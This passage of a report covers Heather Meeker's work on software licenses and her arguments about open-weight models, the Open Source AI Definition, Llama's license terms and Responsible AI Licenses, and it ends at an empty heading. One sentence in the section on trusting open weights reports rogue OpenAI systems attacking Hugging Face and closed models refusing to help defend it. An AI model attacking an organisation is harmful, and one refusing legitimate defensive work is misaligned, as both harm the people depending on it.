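# Heather Meeker on open-weight model licensing and responsible-AI licenses

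## Heather Meeker's career and the licenses she drafted before AI

Heather Meeker is an American technology lawyer who specializes in open source software, whose source code anyone may use, study, change and share. She has advised companies on it since the mid-1990s, wrote the handbook *Open (Source) for Business*, and helped write several of the licenses under which companies publish their code. Since 2023 she has also argued about what "open" can mean for artificial intelligence models, which are produced by training and have no source code. Much of that argument draws on distinctions she made in the software disputes of 2018 to 2021, when she was writing licenses that leading figures in the open source movement attacked as proprietary.

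Meeker programmed business applications and worked as a professional musician before she became a lawyer. She earned her law degree at Berkeley, according to the American Law Institute's *Heather J. Meeker*. Soon after she began practicing, clients started asking whether they could use code that strangers were giving away. Most lawyers told them no. Meeker told Ben Rometsch in *Interview with Heather Meeker* (2021), a podcast of the software company Flagsmith, that she decided the right answer was "Yes, but" and had to work out the caveats herself because she could find little practical guidance. She made the subject her career after the dot-com crash, when companies were looking for cheap software.

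She is now a partner at Tech Law Partners, a technology transactions firm, and a co-founder of Chinstrap Community, a resource center for founders and funders of commercial open source businesses. Stanford Law School's biography *Heather Meeker* (2026) lists her as the primary drafter of the Elastic License 2.0 and a member of the core drafting team for the Mozilla Public License 2.0. In May 2026 she and Sabir Ibrahim launched a directory of more than 1,000 commercial open source companies, which she introduced in her *Announcing COSSmology* (2026).

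She has also been an investor through OSS Capital, a fund that started in October 2018 and backs early-stage companies that build on open source. She was general partner there in April 2023, and the fund's website, *OSSC for an open future*, still listed her as founding partner in October 2024. Her present role is unclear, because her Stanford biography mentions no fund, but Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who has drafted licenses with her, still called OSS Capital her firm in the *Open Core Ventures Source Available License Version 1.0* (2026). In 2024 the fund's portfolio included the AI companies Stability AI, Liquid AI and Nous Research, and many of the software companies that moved to restricted licenses were her legal clients. So she has had a stake both in the success of open source and in companies' freedom to hold some code back. She acknowledged part of this in 2026, when an interviewer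 for Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* asked about an open letter in favor of open AI models and she replied that she "might not be objective". Her stake is most relevant to her claim that restricted licenses do open source little harm.

### What a software license permits

Copyright lets a program's author control who may copy it, change it and pass it on. A license is the author's permission to do those things, on the author's terms. Meeker (2018), in *source available scorecard*, a blog post she later revised, points out that US law lets the owner of a copy run it without a license, so a vendor who wants to limit how customers use the program has to get them to agree to a contract. This is why commercial software has an "accept" button. The exception covers only one copy on one machine, so a company that deploys thousands of copies in the cloud needs permission.

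The Free Software Foundation, which the programmer Richard Stallman founded, defines free software by four freedoms. Meeker uses the same list to explain open source in Meeker's *Open Source Software Licensing in Our Brave New World* (2023), a set of slides for company lawyers:

- Freedom 0, or Freedom Zero: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
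- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on changed copies.

The Open Source Initiative, a separate body that approves licenses, uses a longer text, the Open Source Definition. Its fifth clause bans discrimination against persons or groups, and its sixth bans discrimination against fields of endeavor. A license therefore fails if it excludes the military, a named competitor, or everyone who charges money. Meeker considers these two clauses, along with the eighth (no tying to one product) and the tenth (technological neutrality), the Definition's less pithy version of Freedom Zero. She also complained that the Definition had gone more than twenty years without an update and was becoming "more like a holy text than a working definition".

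Open source licenses fall into two families. Permissive licenses, such as MIT, BSD and Apache, allow nearly everything and require little more than keeping their notices. Copyleft licenses, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who passes on a changed version to share the changes on the same terms. Both families count as open source because neither restricts who may use the software or for what purpose. Meeker rarely recommends copyleft to a young company. She told Rometsch that it slows adoption because many organizations have internal rules against it.

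Meeker's most controversial work grew out of a gap in copyleft. The duty to share usually arises when someone distributes the software. A cloud company that runs a database on its own servers and rents out access isn't distributing the software, so it has no duty to share. The Affero GPL (AGPL) extends the duty to some programs that people use over a network, but several database companies considered it too weak and too unclear to help them against Amazon.

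### The Commons Clause

According to Mitchell (2019), in *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause*, those companies pooled their resources and hired Meeker to write one set of terms for all of them. The Commons Clause was released in 2018. The official Commons Clause website names her as the drafter, while she says she "coordinated the drafting". The clause is a rider of three short paragraphs that a developer attaches to an existing open source license. Everything in that license stays in force, except that it "does not grant to you, the right to Sell the Software". To "Sell" means to use any of the licensed rights to provide others, for a fee, with something whose value comes "entirely or substantially" from what the software does.

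The website gives the example of Redis Graph, an add-on module for the Redis database. A developer may build an application on Redis Graph and sell the application, but a company may not rename the module ElastiGraph and rent it out as an online service. The company loses Freedom Zero because it may not run the program for paid hosting. The definition of "Sell" also covers selling bare copies of the module, changed or unchanged, which limits Freedoms 2 and 3. Users keep the freedom to study the code and adapt it for their own use.

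Redis Labs applied the clause to several of its modules in August 2018. Edge's *Redis modules and the Commons Clause* (2018) reported that two other database companies, Neo4j and Dgraph, had also adopted it. DeVault's *The Commons Clause will destroy open source* (2018) accused Redis Labs of stealing the work of outside contributors. Bradley Kühn's *Software Freedom Ensures the True Software Commons* (2018) called the clause a proprietary license disguised by talk of sustainability. Fedora, a Linux distribution, refused all software under the clause, and in October developers from Fedora and Debian forked the Redis modules (continued the code as a separate project), as Linux Pro Magazine's *Redis Labs Modules Forked* (2018) reported.

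Some critics objected to the drafting, and they had a good case. Brasseur (2018), in *Commons Clause is a Legal Minefield and a Very Bad Idea*, argued that a freelancer who helped a client with one of the modules would break the license, since the text expressly counts fees for consulting and support. According to the website's FAQ, consulting is fine, but the FAQ is not the license, and a freelancer facing a lawsuit would have to argue over the word "substantially". Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found such imprecision odd from a lawyer as experienced as Meeker. Mitchell guessed that Meeker had taken down the companies' own description of the behavior they wanted to stop and turned it into legal language only as far as she had to.

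Others objected to the name. At a Columbia Law School panel in November 2018, recorded in the Software Freedom Law Center's *Transcript* (2018), Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and board member of the Open Source Initiative, said that "Commons Clause" suggested Creative Commons, and that Redis Labs had for a time described the restricted modules as under approved open source licenses. Meeker had not seen that description and disagreed that the company had misled anyone; its announcement had stated early on that the software was not open source. When the moderator called the clause camouflaged proprietary licensing, Meeker replied that it was proprietary but "not camouflage". Still, Fontana's worry had some basis. Changelog's *Will Commons Clause destroy open source?*, a news item for programmers, stated that the clause "is open source".

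### PolyForm and Blue Oak

On the same panel, Meeker complained that nearly all proprietary licenses are one-offs, so a lawyer checking a company's software has to work out each one with no community discussion to consult. Open source licenses are easy by comparison. She wanted any developers who were going to restrict their code regardless to have standard, readable terms that at least kept the source visible.

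The PolyForm Project followed within months. Mitchell (2019) announced it in May in *PolyForm Project*, and the first five licenses came out in July. Musicians and photographers had long been able to pick a ready-made noncommercial license from Creative Commons, but programmers had nothing comparable. PolyForm's Noncommercial license allows any noncommercial use and gives a first-time violator 32 days after written notice to correct the violation. Perimeter bars uses that compete with the software itself, and Shield bars uses that compete with the company that provides it. Other PolyForm licenses limit use to small businesses, internal purposes or a free trial.

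All of these are source-available licenses, meaning the code is public but its use is limited. Unlike the Commons Clause, they stand alone, so nobody will see the name "Apache 2.0" on a PolyForm license and assume that Apache's permissions apply. This removes one cause of the confusion that Fontana described. Meeker later wrote that the Commons Clause was no longer much used and had served mainly as a catalyst. In February 2026, she and Sid Sijbrandij of the investment firm Open Core Ventures co-signed *OCV's new source available license is a simple alternative to closed-source licenses*. It announced terms that let people read, modify and test code but require a commercial agreement for production use. Mitchell first credited Meeker with writing that license, then withdrew the attribution.

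At the opposite end of the range, she and Mitchell both contributed to the Blue Oak Model License, a modern permissive license in plain language. In *Heather Meeker on "Ethos Licensing"*, Mitchell compares such licenses to a "FREE" sign on a box of housewares left in the street. Meeker would often go further. She told Rometsch that authors who do not care what happens to a piece of code should give up their copyright altogether and spare everyone the copyright notices.

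### Restricted, but not open source

In the same interview, Meeker gave a rule that covers both kinds of work. A company may restrict its license if its business requires that, but it must not "call something open source when it's not". She tells her clients and the fund's companies to reserve the phrase for classic open source licenses, such as those the Open Source Initiative has approved. Her reasons are partly commercial. If a company misuses the phrase, she argues, a philosophical argument will overshadow its product launch, and a private company has already lost that argument. The rule clearly bears on AI developers such as Meta, whose Llama license also carries restrictions.

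Asked for the dividing line in as few words as possible, she named Freedom Zero. She defends it on practical grounds. A company that receives open source software doesn't have to track how it uses the software, so it doesn't need to count users or servers or keep a list of permitted purposes. Copyleft and notice requirements take work, but they apply when a company distributes the software, which it can anticipate. Use is harder to follow because, she said, most people cannot keep track of what their colleagues do with software once it is inside an organization. At Columbia, Oracle's Jim Wright had described this same burden and blamed it on the Commons Clause, which she had drafted. He had told his developers to check every Redis module, in every release "now and forevermore", in case someone had added the clause.

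When Meeker defends Freedom Zero, she is defending what users are promised when software is called "open source". She does not claim that every programmer owes the world that promise, and she declines to answer the moral question because, she says, nobody wants lawyers to answer it. Her position is therefore consistent, and it explains how she could write commercial limits for her clients while objecting to what she named "ethos licenses" in 2019, open-source-style licenses with ethical limits on use. Her complaint is strongest where a restricted license benefits from the reputation of open source.

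The distinction between open source and source-available is less clear for the strongest copyleft licenses. In 2018 MongoDB, another database company, adopted its own license, the Server Side Public License. It lets anyone offer MongoDB as a service if they publish the code that runs the service. Meeker does not class the license as source-available, because it forbids no purpose; she sees the dispute as being about how far copyleft may reach. Fontana considered the restriction so severe that it went far beyond the AGPL, and the Open Source Initiative never approved the license. The license therefore passes Meeker's Freedom Zero test, but her advice to Rometsch would still rule out calling it open source.

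Her rule about labels has doubtful legal support. Neo4j had combined the AGPL with the Commons Clause. A small company, PureThink, removed the clause, relying on an AGPL term that lets recipients remove "further restrictions", and advertised the result as free and open source. A US court held that PureThink could not remove the clause and that its advertising was therefore false. The Open Source Initiative, in *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, welcomed this as a ruling that software under such terms cannot be called open source. Mitchell (2022) thought that reading was exactly wrong, because both sides had accepted that the truth of the advertising depended on whether PureThink could remove the clause, so the court never had to decide what "open source" means. The removal question then went to the Ninth Circuit, where the Software Freedom Conservancy,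 in *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025), sided with users who want to remove such clauses.

Eben Moglen, founder of the Software Freedom Law Center, raised the deepest objection to the Commons Clause with Meeker in person, and honest labels do not answer it. He said that businesses hurt by Amazon have a real problem but should not solve it at the expense of users' rights. Meeker compares a source-available license with the closed product that a worried company would otherwise sell, and judges that source-available software probably displaces more closed software than open source. Moglen compared it with what users already had, and pointed out that these companies were relicensing existing projects. Her comparison is fair for a new product that would never have been open, but his is the fair one for the Redis modules, which had been open source. Their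 users kept Freedom Zero only in the old versions, which Debian and Fedora developers took over and maintained.

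## What "open" means when the thing released is a set of model weights

Meeker's rule against wrongly calling something open source works only if people agree on what the term means. Most people accept the Open Source Definition for software, but there was no such agreement for AI models when Meeker turned to the subject. In her April 2023 slides for company lawyers, she wrote that open AI "in the generic sense is not yet defined". She separates what people may do with a model from what they can find out about it, two questions that software licensing could treat as one.

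### No source code behind the weights

A programmer writes source code in a language that people can read, and another program translates it into the binary file that a computer runs. Anyone who has the source can see what the software does, change a line and produce a new binary. To make a machine learning model, developers instead run training software over a large body of data. The software adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, until the model's output fits the data. Meeker told Stanford Law School in 2026 that the problem with applying "open source" to such a model is that "there's no source". Nobody wrote a readable text that was then translated into the weights.

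She added that open source made software transparent and reproducible, but that releasing weights does not do the same for a model. People who download the weights cannot tell from them how the model reaches its answers. They also cannot easily rebuild the model, because training is very hard to repeat even with the original materials. Three years earlier, in *To trust AI, it must be open and transparent. Period*, Meeker had made the same point about repairs. Programmers need the source code to fix a program, but fixing a model requires the training software, the data, a plan for the training "and so forth".

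A developer can still grant permission. Someone who has the weights needs to know whether intellectual property law, or any other law, allows them to do what they want with the file. Meeker calls this openness "in the sense of licensing and rights", as opposed to transparency or reproducibility. She adds that people who say "open weights" usually mean either a free download or complete discretion over the weights, and only the latter preserves Freedom Zero.

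### The Open Weights proposal of 2023

Meeker tried to give the term a fixed meaning. In June 2023, she announced in *Toward an Open Weights Definition* that OSS Capital was collecting public comments on a draft. Joseph Jacks, the fund's founder, had recently posted about the issue and drawn a lot of interest. She argued that developers and users needed a definition soon because they were already choosing between models without one. The fund put the draft on GitHub and dedicated it to the public domain.

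The proposal was to follow the four freedoms closely, preserving Freedom Zero and the ban on discrimination. It deliberately left out ethics, privacy, human rights and the clearing of rights in training data. Meeker considered these important but slow to settle, and she encouraged others to write ethical licenses or take part in legislation. The project's first introduction, OSS Capital's *Open Weights* (2023), more bluntly expressed a wish to avoid a ban on AI by governments that "perceive AI as a threat to their power". A later version, Open-Weights' *Open Weights*, dropped that sentence and acknowledged that the definition might need revision if regulators reached a consensus.

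The proposal came with a model license, which AboutCode's license database preserves as the *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*. It has four short clauses. The first covers any AI-specific material the licensor designates, which may include software and data as well as the model. The second permits everything that would otherwise infringe the licensor's intellectual property, including copyright, patents and trade secrets, but grants no trademark or publicity rights. The third lets recipients who change the material and pass it on choose their own terms, though they must still tell the next person about the original license where that person needs it. The fourth disclaims warranties and liability. The license doesn't limit who may use a model or for what purpose.

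The third clause is hard to reconcile with the project's introduction, which described studying and modifying weights as "non-trivial, or functionally impossible". That description is fair for studying but wrong for modifying. Developers routinely fine-tune models by continuing the training on a smaller set of new data, which requires the weights but not the original data. In an exploratory analysis of models on the hosting site Hugging Face, gabtos found that the overwhelming majority of "open" models build on larger ones. So Freedom 1, the freedom to study and change, still partly applies, because people can change a model even though they cannot read it.

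The project planned no copyleft version because, it said, copyleft does not translate well to weights. Its introduction did not elaborate, but copyleft requires people to share source code, and weights have none. A license could instead require people to publish their fine-tuned weights, but the next recipient would get another unreadable file. The requirement would also not cover companies that only sell access to their version, the gap that had brought database companies to Meeker in 2018.

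She thought the hardest problem was deciding what a licensor must disclose before anyone may call the material open. The model license does not solve this, because the licensor picks the material. As the license is worded, a company could designate a bare file of weights as the material, publish no code to run it and disclose nothing about its training.

The project seems to have stalled. Its repository shows 29 commits (saved changes), five contributors and no published release. The license still has "[URL TBD]" in place of its own address, and its last clause exempts "the license", evidently meaning the licensor, from liability. Another group, OpenWeight, later drafted a separate *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, which Bridgwater (2025) covered for Forbes in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*. The OWD starts from the opposite premise, that the training data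 is a model's true source, and reserves "open weight" for models whose data is missing or lacks a suitable license.

### The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over data

OSS Capital had also committed to sponsor the Open Source Initiative's work on its own definition, and Meeker hoped the two efforts would fit together. The Initiative completed its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in late 2024. Like her proposal, it protects use for any purpose, but it differs on disclosure. *The Open Source AI Definition* requires "Open Source weights" to come with the code and the data information used to produce them. The Initiative says elsewhere that open weights alone are not enough because they come without the training process, the code or full details of the data. A release of only weights under a permissive license therefore gives users the rights that Meeker's proposal was designed to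 protect but does not meet the OSAID.

According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the Initiative first pushed for the release of the training data itself, then compromised on "data information", meaning detailed documentation where a developer cannot share the data. Richard Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer who had argued with Meeker over the Commons Clause, told TechTarget that there are still strong arguments for treating training data as the counterpart of source code. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation replied, in effect, that developers often have no right to pass their data on, so such a strict rule would prevent open distribution altogether.

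Meeker's view is closer to Dolan's. She calls data "the sticking point" and told Stanford that fully releasing it is "probably functionally impossible" for most models in real demand. One reason is the quantity of data, and in her 2023 slides she gave another, that training data is subject to "a minefield of licenses, and lack of licenses".

The dispute is over whether training data is source code in another form. If it is, weights resemble a binary, and nobody would call a program open source just because its binary had a permissive license. Meeker argues that weights are not a translation of anything, and the popularity of fine-tuning supports her, since most people who adapt a model start from its weights. However, Lawfare pointed out in an assessment of Meta's Llama 3.2 that users without the training data can tinker with existing weights but cannot retrain the model to produce new ones.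 A hospital needs only the weights to make a model write in its house style, but a researcher who suspects that the model learned from biased records needs to see those records.

Asked whether any company offers a truly open source language model, Meeker said that a number are available with unrestricted rights, but that she knows none she would call "fully open source", because of the data. Taken literally, this goes too far. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) notes that the research institute AI2 has released OLMo, and the research group EleutherAI has released Pythia, with weights, code and training data. Both show that a developer can publish a language model's training data if it plans to. Meeker's narrower claim, about the models people care about using, holds up better. RedMonk's Stephen O'Grady left OLMo and Pythia out of the article's survey because they were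 not particularly competitive, though their market position does not make them less open.

### Can open weights earn trust?

The Open Source Initiative published Meeker's 2023 essay, labeled as a sponsor's opinion, to introduce a series of online talks about its definition. She wrote that open source needs "one overarching quality: transparency". She argued that people would want to know how an AI system works if it screened them for a job or a medical treatment, or decided a prison sentence. Without transparency, she warned, AI could lose the public's trust before it did much good, as cryptocurrency had.

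This is hard to reconcile with the proposal she had announced in June, which began from the premise that nobody can read weights. The essay itself explains why the proposal cannot deliver what she wants. Since a model's output does not reveal how the model produced it, she wrote, all anyone can do is "look at the inputs to see if its training was correct", but open weights in her sense come with no duty to show the inputs. In her own example, a court could use a sentencing model whose weights anyone may download under the MIT license, and the defendant would still not know why the model recommended prison or what records it was trained on. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, makes the same objection to open-weight releases in general, arguing that they benefit from the good name of open source while offering few of its advantages.

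Open weights allow outsiders to test a model. The defendant's lawyers could run the same version on thousands of invented cases and see whether the recommendation changes with the defendant's age or address. These tests can reveal a bias, though they don't explain it. If the model were available only as a closed service, the company could block the tests or change the model partway through.

Users also gain control. Meeker stresses that people who run a model on their own machines can keep their information private. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, which was attacked by rogue OpenAI systems. Closed models refused to help because of their built-in guardrails, so Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. These are good reasons to want open weights, but neither benefit helps anyone understand how the model works.

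By 2026 Meeker had moved closer to admitting the gap. She told Stanford that open and closed models are equally opaque at present and that the challenge is to achieve transparency at all. Part of her answer is for developers to disclose how they trained a model, so that others can spot a biased method. This is nearer to the OSAID than to her own proposal. She also thinks researchers may learn to unpack models, perhaps suddenly, and argues that open models will look stronger as they do. Her argument is sound in that outsiders could apply such methods only to weights they possess, but it rests on the hope that such methods will arrive. She would also like governments to use only open models, for the sake of due process, under whatever definition they adopt. The definition matters more than she suggests, since one that covered only rights in the weights would do little for due process.

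Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects more broadly that open source AI is "vibes-based" and a false promise, because the infrastructure behind AI is so concentrated in the United States and China (AI Now Institute, 2026). Meeker's test does not address this objection because it concerns legal permission, and a right to retrain a very large model is of little use to someone who cannot pay for the computers.

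### Three releases compared

Meeker's criteria are easier to apply than to state in general, so the entries below apply them to three kinds of release. The verdicts are this report's, not hers.

| Release | May anyone use the weights for any purpose? | Can outsiders examine the training data? | Open weights in Meeker's sense? | Open source AI under the OSAID? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under MIT or Apache, without data | Yes | No | Yes | Not without training code and detailed data information |
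| Weights, code and data, all under open source licenses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 4 | No | No, Meta describes it only in general terms | No | No |

Meta promoted Llama for years as open source, but the Llama 4 Community License Agreement restricts its use. The best-known restriction applies to large companies. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release, the company must ask Meta for a license, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". Until Meta agrees, the company has no rights under the agreement. Fortune (2023) reported that the relevant month for Llama 2 was June 2023. Because the license fixes the date, a start-up that passes 700 million users a year later keeps its rights in that version.

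The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses prohibited using the model or its output to improve a competing language model. Comparing license texts in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, Mitchell found that Meta had dropped this ban in July 2024. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms the change, although TechTarget still listed the old ban in 2026. Since the change, developers who train a model on Llama's output and distribute it have had to begin the new model's name with "Llama". Users must still follow an acceptable use policy. The Llama 4 policy gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, except as end users of someone else's product.

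Like source-available licenses, these terms protect the owner from competitors, but they restrict different people and uses. The Commons Clause stops everyone from selling a hosted version of the software. Llama's user threshold stops a few giant companies from using the model at all but lets a small company charge for hosting it. The old output ban reached further than PolyForm's license against competing products, because it still restricted the use of text the model had written even after the user had deleted the model. In Meeker's terms, all of these restrictions deny someone Freedom Zero. Lawfare found that Meta could fix most of Llama 3.2's departures from the Open Source Definition by editing the license, but not the missing training data.

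Meeker does not appear to have published a view on whether Llama is open source. TED's summary of her talk *Why we need open-source AI* calls AI companies' open source branding "inconsistent and confusing" but names no company. Her 2021 advice about the phrase "open source" would rule Llama out, but she gave it before Llama existed. The Open Source Initiative explicitly rejected the label in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, objecting to the license's limits on some commercial users and some purposes.

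The nearest thing to a classification with her involvement is a set of five categories that Sijbrandij (2023), in *AI weights are not open "source"*, drew up with her input:

- **Proprietary:** no use without the owner's explicit permission.
- **Collaborator:** noncommercial use by approved partners under a confidentiality agreement.
- **Available:** noncommercial use by anyone.
- **Ethical:** commercial use, but with limits on fields or behavior, as in the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL).
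- **Open:** use on terms that meet the Open Source Definition.

Sijbrandij classified the first Llama, which Meta had given only to selected researchers, as "collaborator". Llama 2 came out three weeks later and fits none of the five categories well. Its acceptable-use policy makes it "ethical", but its cap on the number of users is unrelated to ethics.

### How many models are open

In June 2026 O'Grady sorted RedMonk's sample of 68 well-known models using a four-tier openness scale that the G7 governments had just published. On that scale, "Open Weights AI" means weights and code under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which is close to how Meeker uses the term. He counted 28 closed models, 20 with open weights and 20 in a lower tier, "Weights Available AI", whose licenses restrict use. None reached either of the two tiers called open source AI. By September RedMonk was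 tracking 96 models and classed 51 percent as open to some degree, down from 59 percent. Because the sample had grown, the drop does not prove that developers are closing their models.

The same surveys show that people use the term loosely. Two weeks before the June count, RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) used "open weight" for models whose licenses restrict use, with Llama as the main example, and "fully open" for those under approved licenses. Labels on individual models are no more reliable. O'Grady notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released its K2 model under a license that carried MIT branding but was not open source.

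Meta has shifted its wording too. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg was still calling for American "open source models" to be the best in the world. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) used "open-weight" instead. The new term doesn't imply that the source code is available, but given how people use it, a company's lawyers would still have to read the license to learn whether the company has Freedom Zero, and often there is no license to read. More than half of the models in the Hugging Face sample that gabtos analyzed had an "unknown license", so users can download them for free but have no stated permission to use them.

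## Licenses that forbid harmful uses

Some developers let people download, change and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses, as a compromise between a permissive license and no release. Sijbrandij's "ethical" category covers such terms, and Llama's use policy contains some. The best-known licenses of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Meeker had objected to such restrictions in 2019, when programmers were trying them on ordinary software, and in 2023 she applied part of her critique to AI.

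### How a RAIL works

According to RAIL, the initiative that has promoted these licenses since 2019, a RAIL license must forbid certain uses and contain a flow-down clause, which obliges anyone who passes on the model or an altered version to impose at least the same limits. The prefix "Open" in OpenRAIL means the owner charges nothing and lets people license their own versions as they like, provided they keep the list of forbidden uses. An OpenRAIL is still not an open source license, because it denies Freedom Zero.

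*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues for this approach and includes a sample license based on the permissive Apache 2.0. The sample grants a free, worldwide right to copy, change and distribute the material, but forbids uses such as spreading propaganda or imitating someone's voice to damage their reputation. If a user breaks these rules, the owner may end the license, demand that the user destroy all copies, and announce the violation on its website for a year.

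They argue that lawmakers deliberate for a long time and often lack technical experience, while a developer can write a license right away and knows where a particular model fails. One of their examples is a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States. Its license could forbid using it to forecast weather anywhere else, a rule too narrow for a legislature to take up.

### Two borderline uses

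In her April 2023 slides, Meeker reproduced the list of forbidden uses that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its eleven items include breaking any applicable law and exploiting minors. She did not apply the items to particular cases in the slides, so the two cases here are not hers.

One item forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Suppose a nurse has a language model released under the same list rewrite a doctor's discharge instructions in plain words. This may be forbidden even though the advice came from the doctor, because the patient will follow the model's wording, including any mistake about the dose. Checking the text wouldn't exempt her, since the list bans some legal decisions only if they are "fully automated" but doesn't limit the medical item in that way. The license generator that RAIL's promoters put online in 2024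 makes exceptions to its medical clause for accredited systems, supervised research and properly certified use under a medical professional's oversight.

Another item forbids generating information for use in the "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes". Its examples, such as predicting that someone will commit fraud, suggest that the drafters were worried about how the authorities would use the model. Read literally, the item also forbids a refugee charity from using the model to translate an applicant's testimony. It would also forbid a defendant's lawyers from testing a sentencing model for bias and showing the court the results, although such testing is one of the main benefits of having the weights. A judge might well read the item more narrowly, but a cautious charity couldn't be sure of that.

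### Vague terms and the cost of checking them

This kind of uncertainty is the first of four objections Meeker raised in *Good and not Evil* to what she called ethos licenses. She began with the license for JSON, a widely used data format. Clients had been asking her about this license for years because it added one sentence to ordinary permissive terms: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The sentence violates Freedom Zero, but it caused little practical trouble because most users could convince themselves that they were not doing evil.

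Newer licenses were more ambitious. Anti-996, named after a work schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, requires users to obey local labor law or, where no working law exists, core international labor standards. Meeker considered it the most professional of the group, but it is incompatible with the GPL, which prohibits added conditions. The Hippocratic License forbids uses that knowingly harm people's physical, mental or economic well-being in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Meeker doubted that any lawyer could responsibly tell a client whether it complied. She predicted a "crazy quilt" of incompatible and often vague terms, and thought that nobody would probably adopt the software, since even a morally upstanding company would have to pay to check its compliance.

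Mitchell replied on the same day that open licensing had been ethos licensing too. The GPL was written for ethical reasons, and it created the compatibility problem. The legal terms it borrowed, such as "derivative work", were vague when applied to software and still are. He argued that lawyers who feel sure about the older licenses are relying on familiarity rather than on tests in court.

He is right about vagueness, but his answer is weaker on the cost of compliance. He points out that even medium-sized organizations can't be sure what software their developers use, so nobody can fully vouch for their GPL compliance either. But a company can at least check a product before it ships, whereas a behavioral-use license requires it to keep monitoring its staff.

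Kate Downing, another licensing lawyer, argued in a 2023 essay, "AI Licensing Can't Balance 'Open' with 'Responsible'", that vagueness would probably make some of the restrictions in RAILs unenforceable. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, answered that contract law has no such rule. Courts refuse to enforce vague criminal laws, but they interpret vague contracts, often with a dictionary. They throw out a contract only when a term is so unclear that the two sides may never have made a deal, and then the user has no license at all. He added that IBM repeatedly asked the license's author, Douglas Crockford, for waivers from "Good, not Evil" rather than ignoring it. IBM's caution shows that a vague term can restrain a large company, but it also illustrates the burden that Meeker had in mind.

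### How many models carry these licenses

License data from Hugging Face can be used to check her prediction that nobody would adopt such software. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, collected data on 174,163 model repositories in January 2024, leaving out those with no license. RAILs were the second most common license type, behind Apache at 38.1 percent. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1,704,180 models on the same site, of which almost 650,000 had a license.

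| Date | Models under a RAIL | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | roughly 78,000 (calculated from the share) | 12.1% |

Between the last two counts, the number of RAIL models nearly doubled, but their share halved. The share fell even though the 2025 study used "RAIL" more broadly, for any license with behavioral-use clauses, while the 2024 study counted 3,566 models under the Llama 2 license separately. Open source licenses covered 61.5 percent of licensed models in 2025.

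Taken literally, Meeker's prediction was wrong. But the counts show only which license is attached to a model, not whether anyone weighed its terms or follows them. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and publishes the result must keep the restrictions, so one popular model can lead to thousands of RAIL repositories whose developers chose the model rather than the license. McDuff and colleagues attribute much of the growth to a few high-profile projects and their derivatives. Still, these developers did not avoid the model, as Meeker's argument about cost implied they would. Perhaps many of them never checked whether they complied, much as JSON's users assumed they were obeying its license's ban on evil uses.

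Her argument fits companies better than hobbyists, and the evidence here is mixed. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licenses by downloads instead of repositories in 2024, RAILs fell to fourth place. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioral-use clauses, then released R1 under the MIT license. But Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open source license and then back to a RAIL.

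The "crazy quilt" has partly come about. The online generator offers ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones, which allows 32,768 combinations before any edits. In its first fourteen months, people used it to make 308 licenses, about half with customized clauses. McDuff and colleagues found that the major licenses share a lot of wording, so they differ less than the number of possible combinations suggests. But a developer who combines two RAIL models has to work out which list of restrictions is stricter, and will probably have to obey that one.

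### Causes that pass while the terms remain

Meeker's second objection was that ethos licenses tend to address political issues that fade. Her main example was Lerna, a programming tool. One of its developers changed the license to bar organizations that had contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and named sixteen, including Microsoft, Amazon and Johns Hopkins University. The lead maintainer approved the change, then reversed it and judged its effect almost entirely negative. Meeker asked what would happen to such a ban if ICE changed its policies. She added that a developer can rewrite the terms while alive, but that "only young people" assume someone will always be there to do so.

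She applied this objection to AI in her 2023 slides, writing that ethics are not consistent over time and cultures, "but license terms are forever". The objection applies less to RAILs than to the Lerna license, because RAILs name no agencies or companies, and a ban on exploiting children is unlikely to go out of date. Differences between countries are a bigger problem. The first item on the Stable Diffusion list forbids any use that breaks an applicable law, so a journalist who used the model to mock a ruler in a country where that is a crime would also violate the license. Meeker did not give this example, but it fits her point about cultures.

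A developer who improves a model cannot drop a restriction that no longer makes sense, because the flow-down clause requires at least the original limits. The medical exceptions in the newer generator therefore do not apply to a model released under the older list, unless its owner issues new terms.

Mitchell agreed that people cannot write terms that work forever, so he wanted licenses that their drafters can revise over time. RAIL's supporters have particular reason to adopt this idea. McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 that government is best equipped to handle a technology's long-term effects and that licenses fill the gap until it acts. A license with that purpose should end once a law is in place, but the sample license that Contractor and colleagues drafted has no expiry date.

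### Control and persuasion

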